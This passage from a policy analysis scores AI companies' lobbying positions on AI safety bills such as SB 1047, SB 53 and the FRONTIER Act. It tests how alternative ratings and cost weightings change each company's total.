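OpenAI's total is −2, but its positions add up to −7 for 2024 and 2025 and +5 for 2026, even after the deduction for supporting SB 3444. Anthropic's add up to 0 for the earlier period and +6 for 2026. OpenAI's 2026 score matters most for predicting how it is likely to treat the next bill, but both of its scores are needed to judge its whole record.

Old positions should stay on the record because a company can change its mind again, but they can count for less, as they do in LobbyMap. If positions from 2024 and 2025 counted half as much, OpenAI's total would rise to 1.5, tying xAI's for second place, and Anthropic's would stay at 6.

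A company shouldn't be able to rewrite its record after a law has passed, so OpenAI's −1 on SB 53 stands even though it later listed the law among those it had supported.

A change of position on the same bill is harder to score. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 fits LobbyMap's definition of −1, since the company offered to support the bill if it were amended in ways that would have removed some of its duties. Its August letter was neutral. The table uses the August position because it was the last one before the governor decided, but a good record would include both positions with their dates.

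### Bills that developers write themselves

We left Anthropic's draft federal bill out of the table because the company would automatically score +2 on its own draft, and any developer could raise its total by writing bills that no legislator introduces. Including the draft would raise Anthropic's total from 6 to 10 if we rated its added cost at 2, allowing for the state laws it would override.

The draft could instead inform the blank cell for the FRONTIER Act, which covers similar ground. A sympathetic scorer might enter +1, bringing Anthropic's total to 9, because the company proposed outside evaluations and a way to halt dangerous models. A sceptic might enter −1, bringing the total to 3, because the draft's stop order needs a judge's approval and the FRONTIER Act's doesn't. Leaving the cell blank is better until Anthropic takes a position on the FRONTIER Act. The draft would deserve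 credit if legislators introduced it and made it stricter, and Anthropic kept supporting it.

### Changing the doubtful ratings

Anthropic's 0 on SB 1047 is probably the most disputed rating. The Future of Life Institute describes the company's position as "cautious support", which would be +1. A critic could equally defend −1 using LobbyMap's rules. InfluenceMap doesn't use a government proposal as a benchmark once corporate lobbying has significantly changed it, so it might compare Anthropic's position with the bill before the August amendments. The table below shows how this and four other changes affect the cost-weighted totals, before any deduction for trade associations.

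| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 3 |
| Anthropic gets +1 on SB 1047 | 9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 3 |
| Anthropic gets −1 on SB 1047 | 3 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 3 |
| SB 1047 left out | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost ratings 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 10 and 100 | 14 | −83 | −200 | −99 | 100 |
| Opposing a cheap law costs more points | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

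With −1, Anthropic ties with xAI for first place, and under equal counting it falls to 0, level with Meta.

Leaving out SB 1047, as someone who thinks it was a bad bill should, changes the order most. OpenAI then rises to second place, and Google, which has no other position of its own in the table, ties with xAI at zero. Both OpenAI and Google lost six points over SB 1047, so the gap between them in the original table reflects OpenAI's support for audits in 2026.

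Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 also understate how much the laws differ in cost, because each band is roughly ten times as expensive as the one below. Multiplying by 1, 10 and 100 would match the dollar figures better, but then the scores would depend almost entirely on SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, and xAI would finish far ahead of Anthropic because of Musk's post.

When opposition is multiplied by cost, a company loses up to six points for opposing SB 1047 but at most two for opposing SB 53. This is a flaw, because opposing a law that costs almost nothing is stronger evidence of hostility to regulation than opposing one that could bankrupt the company. The last row of the table therefore multiplies opposition by 4 minus the cost rating, which is three for SB 53 and one for SB 1047. (SB 3444 keeps its original rating.) The scores move closer together, but the order stays the same.

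Reasonable critics would probably change several other ratings:

- The RAISE Act could have a cost rating of 1, since the one published estimate of its compliance cost was under $1 million. Anthropic's total would rise to 7.
- Musk's post could score 0 for xAI, since the company itself took no formal position. xAI would then have no points at all.
- OpenAI could score +2 on the FRONTIER Act's audits alone, with a cost rating of 2 for that part of the bill. Its total would rise to −1, just above Meta's.
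- Google could score −1 on SB 1047 because its registered position was conditional and came before the amendments. Meta could score −2 because the Future of Life Institute reports that it lobbied against the bill.

Google would remain last if a critic made only one of the two changes in the final item. With both, Google's cost-weighted total would be −3 and Meta's −5, and Meta would be last.
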